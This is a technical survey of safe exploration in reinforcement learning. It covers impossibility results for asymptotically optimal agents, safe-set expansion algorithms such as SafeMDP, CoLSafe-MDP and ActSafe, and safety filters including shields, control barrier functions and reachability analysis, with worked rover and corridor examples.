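Mistakes are easier to survive when there are finitely many states and the agent can restart. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop both assumptions in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent gets no restarts and could be in any environment that a computer program can describe, including random ones. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still possible from wherever it is. This is a modest demand, since an agent stuck at the bottom of a crater can meet it by getting as much reward as it can there.

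Even so, they prove that such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches that of receiving the maximum reward forever. Suppose the agent has followed some plan n times, such as driving off a ledge. Another environment could match the true one exactly so far but give the maximum reward forever after the plan is next completed. If the agent never carries out the plan again, it can never tell the two environments apart, and in the second one it stays below the optimum forever. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore try the plan again, and the same reasoning applies after every later attempt.

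The agent therefore repeats every plan indefinitely, as long as the situation the plan applies to keeps arising. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is less than 1% after 5,000 attempts. The agent avoids eventual destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They concede that the word does not suit every agent. A person or an autopilot without the means to destroy itself would have lost a great deal of ordinary ability, but a chess program never had those means and loses nothing by lacking them.

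The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. Many reinforcement learning guarantees cover a narrower setting but have a stronger requirement, that regret grow more slowly than time. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done from the start, so it keeps growing forever if the agent is in a trap. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) notes that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments, and credits the result to a 2005 book by Hutter.

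An agent can avoid this fate by giving up on some environments. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½, and the second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this time never comes, a 25% belief that it has already come, and the rest spread over later times. At first, trying the second action once is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another trial then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. It will miss the higher reward if the change comes at step 200, but its prior beliefs make that risk acceptable.

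### Where the prior knowledge comes from

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) classifies work on safe exploration by the assumption that lets an agent identify catastrophic actions without trying them. Five kinds of prior knowledge are common.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that without a safe seed, the agent could not certify any state and its first action would be unconstrained. To leave the seed, their agent also needs to know the result of every move and a Lipschitz constant for the safety function, which lets it infer the safety of nearby states from measurements. The method then guarantees that every step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the designer chooses. An engineer can often supply a safe seed, for instance by picking a level landing site. The Lipschitz constant is harder to obtain.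 Murali and colleagues say that it can be estimated from data, but the steepest change in a sample shows only that the constant is at least that large. If all the data come from gentle ground, the estimate may be too low at the crater's edge.

Models come from physics, design documents or measurement. An orbiting camera can map a crater without risk to the rover. Measuring how wheels grip loose gravel may require driving on it, but engineers can do that with a test vehicle on Earth. The safety guarantee covers only model errors within the range the designers allowed for, and Castellano and colleagues note that methods that plan for the worst case perform poorly when that range is wide.

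Dalal and colleagues use logged data, which a system already in operation can supply, to train a model of the safety limits before learning starts. They collected their data in simulation, running 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and ending each at a time limit or a violation. Collecting the data was therefore unsafe, and the zero violations they report cover only the later training run. They compare the early endings to real plants, where a conservative controller takes over once a warning is raised. Logs from careful human operators would be safer to collect, but they may contain few examples close to the limits, which are the ones most needed to train the model.

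A fallback policy may be an older controller with a long record of safe operation. That record covers only the states in which the controller has run, and a learning agent may hand over control in a state outside it. For example, switching off a helicopter's motor is a safe fallback just above the ground but fatal at 50 metres, so someone must already know the height at which it becomes unsafe.

The last kind of knowledge comes from an overseer, who can supply it during training. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Their approach requires a mentor whom the designers trust not to cause the harm in question, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. People acquire such skill partly in simulators and under supervision, and partly from other people's accidents. The agent must also ask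 for help often enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm that does not query its mentor constantly is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They find an exception when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

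## Expanding a region known to be safe

An agent with a safe seed and a Lipschitz constant can leave the seed while entering only states it has already shown to be safe. It measures how safe its current state is, calculates how close the nearest danger could be, and moves only within that distance. Measurements at the newly visited states then let it expand the region again. Such algorithms first tuned controller settings, then guided simulated rovers across maps, and now also control robots with continuous motion.

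### The loop in a corridor

A rover is in cell 0 of a corridor of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each cell s has a safety value g(s), for instance the steepest slope the rover can manage minus the slope of the ground. A cell is safe if its value is at least the threshold h = 0. The rover knows that cell 0 is safe and that the value changes by at most L = 1 from one cell to the next. It does not know the values, which are 2.6, 1.9, 1.3, 0.9 and −0.1 for cells 0 to 4.

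The rover first measures the cell it is in. Its sensor is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it averages several readings. The average of n readings has a standard error of 0.6/√n, and a confidence interval extending two standard errors on either side of the average contains the true value about 95% of the time. If four readings in cell 0 average 2.6, the interval runs from 2.0 to 3.2. The rover uses the lower end, l(0) = 2.0, as its pessimistic estimate.

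The Lipschitz constant then turns this lower bound into a statement about cells the rover has never visited. A cell s counts as certified if some cell s′ in the current safe region satisfies

$$l(s') - L \cdot d(s, s') \ge h$$

where d is the distance between the two cells. From cell 0, the value in cell 1 must be at least 1.0 and in cell 2 at least 0, but in cell 3 it could be as low as −1.0. The rover may therefore go as far as cell 2.

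Four readings in cell 2 average 1.3, which gives a lower bound of 0.7. The value in cell 3 could then be as low as −0.3, so the rover can't enter it yet. But the upper bound for cell 2 is 1.9, and a value that high would make cell 3 safe to enter, so the rover keeps measuring. After 36 readings with the same average, the lower bound is 1.1. The value in cell 3 must then be at least 0.1, so the rover can enter.

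The expansion ends in cell 3. The true value there is 0.9, which is less than the maximum change L allows over one cell, so no number of readings can establish that cell 4 is safe. In this corridor cell 4 is unsafe, but the rover would also have stopped in cell 3 if cell 4 had been safe, with a value of 0.5.

A rover with a longer map must also decide where to measure next. Turchetta and colleagues call a state an *expander* if a value at the upper end of its confidence interval would certify at least one new state as safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, next measures at the expander with the widest interval. It stops when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are narrower than a tolerance ε. Without the tolerance, the rover would need 145 readings averaging 0.9 in cell 3 before the upper end of that cell's interval fell below 1.0 and it could stop trying to certify cell 4.

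### A way in and a way out

A certified cell can still trap the rover. Suppose a ledge beside cell 2 drops to a lower cell P, one cell's distance away. The lower bound of 1.1 in cell 2 certifies P, but the rover cannot climb back up. The only other way out leads through a cell Q, from which a ramp goes up to cell 3. Q is two cells from cell 2 and one from cell 3, and neither has a lower bound high enough to certify it. A rover in P would break no constraint, but it would have no certified move left. If it could not stand still there, it would have to enter Q without knowing whether Q is safe.

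SafeMDP therefore keeps two sets. The first, S_t, contains every state that the Lipschitz rule certifies in round t. The second, Ŝ_t, contains only the states the agent may visit:

$$\hat{S}_t = \left\{ s \in S_t : s \in R^{\text{reach}}(\hat{S}_{t-1}) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat{S}_{t-1}) \right\}$$

R^reach contains the states within one move of the previous set, and R̄^ret contains the states from which the agent can return to that set through certified states, however long the route. P is not in R̄^ret. If cell 3 were safer and its lower bound reached 1.0, that bound would certify Q. Every state on the route from P through Q to cell 3 would then be certified, so the agent could visit P too.

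The return condition resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent can get home, but it takes less computation to check. Their method solves a large optimisation problem at every step. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the agent already knows where each action leads, so it can look for a way back by searching known transitions, and only the safety values remain uncertain.

With high probability, SafeMDP provably never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that any algorithm could certify if it knew the safety values of its region to within ε. This guarantee covers cell 3 of the corridor when ε = 0.2, because 1.3 − 0.2 − 1 is positive. If ε is 0.4, the rover might still certify the cell, but the guarantee no longer covers it.

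### Gaussian processes

In the corridor, the rover measured each cell separately. Most algorithms in this family instead use a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that lets a reading in one state inform the estimates in others. The designer supplies a *kernel* k(s, s′), which specifies how closely the values in two states are related. Given readings y from t visited states and noise of variance σ², the estimate for any state s has the mean and variance

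$$\mu_t(s) = \mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_t^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(s)$$

Here **k**_t(s) lists the kernel values between s and the visited states, and **K**_t contains those between every pair of visited states. Suppose the kernel is 4·exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance in cells, and the rover has the four readings in cell 0 that averaged 2.6. The two-standard-deviation interval is then 2.54 ± 0.59 in cell 0, 2.24 ± 1.95 in cell 1 and 0.34 ± 3.96 in cell 4, where the readings provide almost no information.

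For a guarantee that covers every state at every time, the theory multiplies the standard deviation by a number larger than two. This multiplier depends on the permitted probability of failure, how much the readings could reveal about the function, and a limit B, which the designer has to supply, on how irregular the function may be.

Sui and colleagues brought these intervals to safe exploration in 2015 with SafeOpt. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) builds on SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small aircraft with four rotors. Each setting of the controller's parameters takes the place of a cell, and an experiment measures how well the setting performs. A setting is safe if its performance is above a minimum, and the search starts from one known to be safe. SafeOpt then tries the setting with the most uncertain performance among those that might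 beat the best one so far or enlarge the safe set.

An engineer can switch from one certified setting to any other, so SafeOpt does not need a return condition. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt and also optimises a robot's policy while keeping exploration safe. According to *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), methods that search over policy parameters in this way are hard to scale beyond a few parameters.

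SafeMDP extended the idea to agents that must move between states, but it only explores. An agent also has a task to do, and the safest region may not contain much reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* presents SNO-MDP, in which the agent knows neither the safety values nor the rewards and models both with Gaussian processes. The agent first expands the safe region and then maximises reward inside it, and its final policy is provably near-optimal. SNO-MDP also keeps an *optimistic* safe set of all states that might still be safe. States outside this set are unsafe with high probability, so the agent need not spend time on them. An early-stopping rule, ES², ends the expansion sooner if the best policy no longer leads out of the region known to be safe.

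The drawback is computing time. The formulas above require inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each reading. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of readings, so doubling the readings makes it take eight times as long. That may be acceptable for a few dozen test flights, but a rover takes readings continually and has a small computer.

### A cheaper estimate

CoLSafe-MDP, a newer algorithm by Murali and colleagues, keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ of each state. The algorithm stores running sums for each state, and a new reading changes only the sums for states within that distance, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of readings.

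The confidence interval around this average has a half-width of

$$\lambda L + \sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{(1+\nu)\left[\ln(1+\nu) + 2\ln(2|S|/\delta)\right]}}{\kappa}$$

where σ limits the noise, κ is the total weight of the nearby readings, ν is the total of their squared weights, |S| is the number of states and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The second term shrinks as readings accumulate. The first does not, because the readings come from states up to λ away, whose values may differ by as much as Lλ. With the settings from the experiments (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 400 states), the half-width is about 0.33 after one reading and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never fall below 0.08.

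This permanent term makes the method more cautious. In the corridor, with L = 1 and λ = 1, the term would be 1.0. An average of the values near cell 2 is below 2.0, so its lower bound would stay below 1.0 and the algorithm would never add cell 3 to the safe set. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands the safe set more conservatively and needs more readings, but they consider the faster computation to outweigh this.

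Murali and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of steps and that the final policy is close to the best safe one, but their bounds are loose. For a half-width of 0.10, the bound on the exploration phase is about 1.5 million moves on an open 20-by-20 grid. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, and the final policy could still fall 20 short of the best safe policy. They expect much faster convergence in practice, because each reading also gives information about neighbouring states.

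Their first test used a synthetic grid of that size with random rewards and safety values. Neither CoLSafe-MDP nor SNO-MDP with early stopping broke the constraint, and both found similarly high rewards. From 50 to 300 iterations, the computing time of CoLSafe-MDP hardly rose, while that of SNO-MDP grew steeply. The second test used 40 by 40 cells of real Martian terrain around a crater, with a slope limit of 29° and about a sixth of the cells unsafe:

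| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Reported number of certified states | 1,979 | 674 |

The last row cannot be right as a count of cells. The grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,330 are safe, so CoLSafe-MDP could have certified at most about twice as many as SNO-MDP. Murali and colleagues report nearly three times as many. The error does not affect the timings, but it leaves unclear how many more cells CoLSafe-MDP certified.

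### Continuous systems

The state of a drone or a car changes continuously rather than from one grid cell to another, and the designers often do not know exactly how the vehicle responds to a command. The agent must then mainly learn the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state.

One approach uses a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number v that is lowest at the target state. If v falls at every step from every state where v is below some level c, a system that starts below c stays below it. The states from which a controller brings the system back to its target form the *region of attraction*. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) describes an algorithm that starts with a rough model and a Lyapunov function and learns this region through experiments. With high probability, the system stays inside the region during these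 experiments.

Suppose a cart's distance from its target is multiplied by an unknown factor at each step. Based on the data, the factor is between 0.5 and 0.9 within one metre of the target, so the cart gets closer. At two metres, the factor could be as high as 1.1 and the cart might move away, so two metres is outside the certified region. Experiments near the region's edge narrow the range of possible factors just beyond it, and the region grows once the top of that range falls below 1.

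Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), used the same principle to improve the policy as well. Their algorithm starts from a safe policy and a Gaussian process model of the dynamics. They prove that, with high probability, the estimated safe region lies inside the true one and the chosen experiments never take the system out of it. The largest region the algorithm can find depends on the Lyapunov function, so a poorly chosen function leaves safe states unexplored. According to As and colleagues, the method also assumes a simulator that can generate data on request, which rules out ordinary online learning.

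Their own algorithm, ActSafe, expands a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states. It keeps every model of the dynamics that fits the data so far. For each policy π′ it computes P_n(π′), the highest expected episode cost under any of these models. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

where d is the cost budget and D limits how much the expected cost can differ between the two policies. This is the corridor rule with the signs reversed, since the agent now has to keep a cost low instead of a safety value high.

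In its first stage, ActSafe ignores the reward and runs the safe policy with the most uncertain outcomes. An agent that only maximised reward might never learn enough to certify the best policy as safe, since that policy may lie outside the initial safe set. The second stage maximises reward. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode and the final policy is near-optimal among those the expansion can reach. The bound on the number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

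In tests by As and colleagues on two standard tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart, ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model and ignored uncertainty did incur safety costs, but ended with a higher reward.

Gaussian processes are impractical for a robot that learns from camera images, so the practical version of ActSafe uses a group of neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. It first collects data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. This period makes up less than 5% of the data, and As and colleagues compare it to supervised operation in a controlled setting. Afterwards, ActSafe still broke the constraint at times on three Safety Gym tasks, but far less than its competitors did. In a harder version of one task, where the robot got a reward only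 at the goal, ActSafe exceeded its budget once.

ActSafe must find the worst model among infinitely many, which in practice requires approximations. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the true one, and the reduced budget covers the remaining difference. The agent must also choose policies that yield a minimum amount of information, and exploration is complete when no safe policy can. Wendl and colleagues instead add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward.

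The guarantee can require an enormous number of samples. If a random model has a probability p of being close enough, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one such model, and p shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If p is e⁻¹⁰ for a system with three variables, the method needs about 66,000 samples, while a comparable system with six variables needs about 1.5 billion. Far fewer samples were enough in Vignola and colleagues' experiments, but the guarantee does not cover those runs.

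The agent stayed within its limits on the pendulum and cart tasks, while a version that used only the average model broke them on both. The method also drove a remote-controlled race car around a stack of tyres, making 60 decisions a second. For this test, it used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes and started from a model trained on earlier real drives. In three runs, it remained safe and earned more reward than the initial policy.

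Both ActSafe and the sampling method guarantee only a limit on the average cost per episode, and Vignola and colleagues leave state-wise safety for such systems to future work.

### The limit of expansion

Data from a larger safe region make the model more accurate, which makes it possible to certify a still larger region as safe. Yang and colleagues ask where this process must stop. They prove that the region can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possible outcomes outside it. This requires the dynamics to be continuous in some way, so they assume a Lipschitz constant, which means that similar actions in similar states lead to similar results.

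Safe equilibrium exploration alternates between two steps. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current uncertain model, then uses all the data from that zone to shrink the model, deleting a possible outcome if every model with that outcome would violate the Lipschitz constant. The process ends at an equilibrium, where the model certifies no new actions and the data rule out no more outcomes. Finding every outcome that could be deleted is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm uses a simpler test that may miss some.

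In one experiment, an object moved along a line with 41 possible positions and 31 possible speeds. The algorithm explored the entire largest feasible zone in eight rounds without a violation. The result depended heavily on prior knowledge near the starting point. When the agent knew the exact dynamics within a radius of 2 around the resting state, it found the entire zone, but with a radius of 1 it found only 0.44% of it. Uncertainty elsewhere mattered much less. When it was ten times higher, the agent still found the full zone, but in 11 rounds instead of 3. On a second task, a pendulum, the algorithm stopped short of the largest zone, possibly because of the simpler test.

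### When an assumption fails

The Lipschitz constant is the assumption that the corridor tests most directly. Its true value there is 1, because of the drop between cells 3 and 4. With other values, the same loop gives different results:

| L used by the rover | Cells it opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 to 4 | The rover enters cell 4, which is unsafe |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | The rover reaches every safe cell and stops |
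| 2 | 0 and 1 | Cells 2 and 3 stay closed although they are safe |

With L = 0.7, the rover can enter the next cell once the lower bound for its current cell reaches 0.7. It can enter cell 3 after four readings in cell 2, and cell 4 after 36 readings in cell 3. The drops between the cells it has measured are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and since none exceeds 0.7, the mistake would become apparent only when the rover took the step that causes the violation. With L = 2, the rover is stuck in cell 1, because that cell's value of 1.9 is slightly below the required 2.

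Too high a constant can therefore stop exploration almost entirely. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with the moving object, the true constant was 1.73. With 1.90, the agent still found the whole feasible zone, but with 2.00 it found just 1.08% of it. They suggest starting from an overestimate and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. This is hard to do when the true value is unknown, because a constant slightly below it also produces a larger region.

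SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP also assume that the agent knows where each action leads. If one move in a hundred carries the rover a cell too far, driving from cell 2 to cell 3 will sometimes put it in cell 4, even though every cell it meant to enter was certified. Under Yang and colleagues' uncertain model, the rover would have to certify every cell a move might end in, so it would not enter cell 3. ActSafe and the sampling method learn the dynamics instead, but they must assume that the dynamics are smooth and the noise follows a known pattern.

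Even with perfect knowledge of L and the transitions, the agent finds only the safe states connected to its seed. If cells 5 to 20 of the corridor were safe, the rover would never reach them, because cell 4 is in the way. Yang and colleagues note that to explore a separate region, the agent must start again inside it, so someone must supply another safe seed. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, because it compares the final policy only with policies reachable from the initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones.

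Finally, the confidence intervals must be as reliable as the algorithm assumes. An interval of two standard errors misses the true value about 5% of the time, so a rover that checks hundreds of cells will probably rely on a wrong one eventually. CoLSafe-MDP divides its permitted failure probability among all states, and between safety and reward. On the grid of 400 cells, this leaves about 0.006% for each interval, or roughly four standard errors for ordinary noise, before any allowance for repeated checks over time.

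Experiments do not always use the confidence intervals that the proofs require. Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's settings to reproduce its results, and they used a fixed width of about two standard deviations, whereas in the theory the number of standard deviations grows as data accumulate. The fixed width may explain the one violation on the Martian terrain, although a poorly chosen kernel could have the same effect. The gap between theory and practice is wider with neural networks. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, their predictions match, and the agent treats the wrong prediction as certain.

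## Blocking unsafe actions with a known model

Engineers often know how a machine behaves before it starts learning, such as how hard it brakes and how far it can slide. With a model of this behavior, they can calculate in advance which actions lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A *safety filter* then checks each action the agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones. The agent can use almost any algorithm to learn by trial and error among the remaining actions.

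### Computing a shield

A *shield* is a safety filter that a program computes from a formal model and a formal safety rule. Suppose a rover is driving towards a cliff. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 cells per step, within a range from 0 to 3. It then moves forward by the new speed. It falls if its distance from the edge drops to zero or less.

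The algorithm begins with all the states in which the rover is still on the ground. In each round, it removes every state from which all actions lead to a fall or to a state removed in an earlier round. The first round removes speed 2 at distance 1, and speed 3 at distances 1 and 2. Speed 3 at distance 3 remains, since the rover can brake and reach distance 1 at speed 2. But that state has now been removed, so the second round removes speed 3 at distance 3. The third round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

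| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Speed 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Speed 2 | round 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Speed 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | stays | stays |

The remaining states form the recoverable set, and the shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in that set. At distance 5 and speed 2, the rover may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate, because accelerating would take it to distance 2 at speed 3, which is outside the set.

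In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treat this calculation as a game. The environment chooses what happens, the agent responds with an action, and the agent wins if it never breaks the rule. The recoverable set consists of the states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. The paper writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold at every step or at the next one, so a rule can also cover timing.

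In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve may therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it above a level of 93. Closing it may lower the level by 3 litres, so when the water is low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The game for this tank has 602 states. The agent's own task is to save heating energy, but the model contains no information about energy.

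Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and all observations so far, the action would create a risk of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows, because the game used to construct the shield treats the agent as the winner as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. For example, if the inflow ever reached 3 litres per second, the shield would no longer guarantee anything.

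A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, which is called *masking*, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it acts after, it replaces the agent's proposed action when that action is unsafe. The agent may also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. Replacement works even with a policy that has stopped learning.

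A shield that must exclude every violation can be too strict if the model includes rare failures. Suppose the rover's brakes fail on 1% of attempts and leave its speed unchanged. Since they could fail every time, an ordinary shield would never let the rover start moving. A *probabilistic shield* instead calculates the lowest chance of a violation the agent can achieve after each action, and blocks the action if this chance exceeds a limit. At speed 1, the risk is 1% at distance 1 but 0.01% at distance 2, where the brakes would have to fail twice. With a limit of 0.1%, the rover may move to distance 2 at that speed but not to distance 1. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the risk still accumulates over many approaches.

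In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) classify *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) as a method that estimates how likely an action is to be safe. They warn that such methods occasionally let an unsafe action through. They also report that in a separate 2020 study, both ordinary and probabilistic shields sped up learning and improved the agent's performance. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with safety rules that contain parameters.

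### Control barrier functions

For a system that moves continuously, a program cannot list the states one by one. A *control barrier function* h replaces the list with a formula whose value is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every step, the filter requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1$$

so h can lose at most a fraction η of its value, and if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

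Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall, currently 2 metres, and η is 0.2. The next distance must be at least 1.6 metres, so the robot can move at most 0.4 metres closer. From 1.6 metres, it can move at most 0.32 metres closer. After ten steps, it is still at least 0.21 metres away. With η = 1, it could cover all 2 metres in one step.

If the agent proposes to move 0.7 metres closer, the filter picks the nearest action that meets the condition, a move of 0.4 metres. For many machines, the rate at which the state changes depends linearly on the action. Krasowski and colleagues point out that finding the nearest action is then usually a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. If the engineers are unsure of the model, they can add a bounded disturbance to it. For a robot that may slip up to 0.1 metres further than intended, the filter would allow a move of only 0.3 metres.

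A barrier function for the car from the earlier example must also account for its speed. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable function is h = x − v²/10, where x is its distance from the wall and v its speed. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, h is 5. If the controller acts ten times a second and the car holds its speed for one step, h drops to 3, but with η = 0.2 it has to stay at 4 or above. The filter therefore makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s², half its full strength. A shield would let the car hold its speed for that step, because the car could still stop in time afterwards. The barrier function slows the car more smoothly, but it also blocks some safe actions.

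The car's barrier function follows from school physics, but the time needed to construct one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Moving obstacles make the task harder still.

Cheng and colleagues (2019) combined a barrier function with reinforcement learning, starting from a rough model and learning the dynamics that the model left out. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the method also trains a neural network to predict the filter's correction. The agent adds this prediction to its action before the check, so the action is often already safe and the filter doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem. The filter still checks every action, so a poor prediction only adds computing time. On a pendulum and a car-following task, the agent learned faster than one without a filter.

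### Planning for the worst disturbance

Wind, slipping wheels and model errors can all push a machine off course. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* calculates the recoverable set on the assumption that they always do so in the most harmful way. The controller plays against a disturbance that can take any value within known bounds. In discrete steps, the value of a state s in this game is

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\, g(s),\; \max_{a}\,\min_{d}\, V\big(f(s,a,d)\big) \right\}$$

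where g(s) is the present distance from danger, a is the controller's action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. V(s) is the smallest distance that the controller can guarantee from then on. If it is positive, the state is recoverable.

Suppose the rover can slide one extra cell whenever it moves on the ground near the cliff. At distance 5 and speed 2, braking takes it to distance 3 in the worst case, and braking again stops it there, so V is 3. The rover must now be at least 3 cells from the cliff at speed 2 and at least 6 at speed 3, compared with 2 and 4 on firm ground.

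Fisac and colleagues (2019) built a general filter on this calculation. Inside the recoverable set, the agent can take any action. At the border, the filter overrides the agent with the action that moves the system away from danger as fast as possible. They argue that this works better in uncertain real conditions than the smallest possible correction. Their method also compares the model's predictions with the system's actual behavior and intervenes earlier if the two disagree.

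Fulton and Platzer, in two papers from 2018 and 2019, also check the model during operation. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Fulton and Platzer prove properties of a controller with an automated theorem prover, then use two monitors, one that checks each action and one that checks whether the last transition fits the model. In the 2019 paper, the agent can start with several candidate models, and the guarantee holds as long as one of them is always correct.

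The main obstacle to Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is computing time. If a program divides each state variable into 100 values, two variables give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the method's practical limit at four state variables, while Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put it at six. A faster alternative, set-based reachability, encloses all the states the system could reach in a simple geometric shape and checks whether the shape touches anything unsafe. For most types of shape, its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of variables. However, it cannot represent safe sets of arbitrary form, so it may reject a safe action because the shape includes unsafe states that the system would never reach.

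### Changing the action and telling the learner

Krasowski and colleagues divide filters by what they do to the agent's actions. Besides masking and replacement, they distinguish *projection*, which chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one, as in the barrier example. The choice affects what the agent explores. At distance 5 and speed 2, suppose the rover's policy accelerates with a probability of 50%, holds its speed with 30% and brakes with 20%. The shield blocks acceleration, and the three types of filter divide its 50% differently:

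| | Holds its speed | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 55% | 45% |
| Projection | 80% | 20% |

Projection therefore keeps the agent close to the limit of what is safe, while random replacement spreads its exploration over all the safe actions.

The designer must also choose what the learning algorithm records when the filter overrules the agent. Suppose the rover proposes to accelerate and the filter makes it hold its speed. If the algorithm records the proposed action with the reward that followed, accelerating will look as good as holding speed, and the policy may keep proposing it indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this acceptable because the filter always corrects the action, but the filter must then stay in place after training. The algorithm can instead record the executed action, or record the proposed action with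 a penalty. Even with a penalty, the final policy may propose unsafe actions, so the filter must still stay in place.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and random disturbances within known bounds. They calculated one safe set for each task and used it for all three types of filter. They trained five common learning algorithms ten times in each configuration. No filtered agent violated a constraint, but the unfiltered agents violated constraints during training, even after their policies had converged.

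Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward on the quadrotor than masking or projection, and penalising the proposed action worked best. The results of the final policies for three algorithms with continuous actions (PPO, TD3 and SAC) show how much this varies. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| Filter and recorded action | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
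| Random replacement, proposed action | −0.39 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Random replacement, proposed action with penalty | −0.28 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Random replacement, executed action | −0.43 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Projection, proposed action | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Projection, proposed action with penalty | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Projection, executed action | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.19 |

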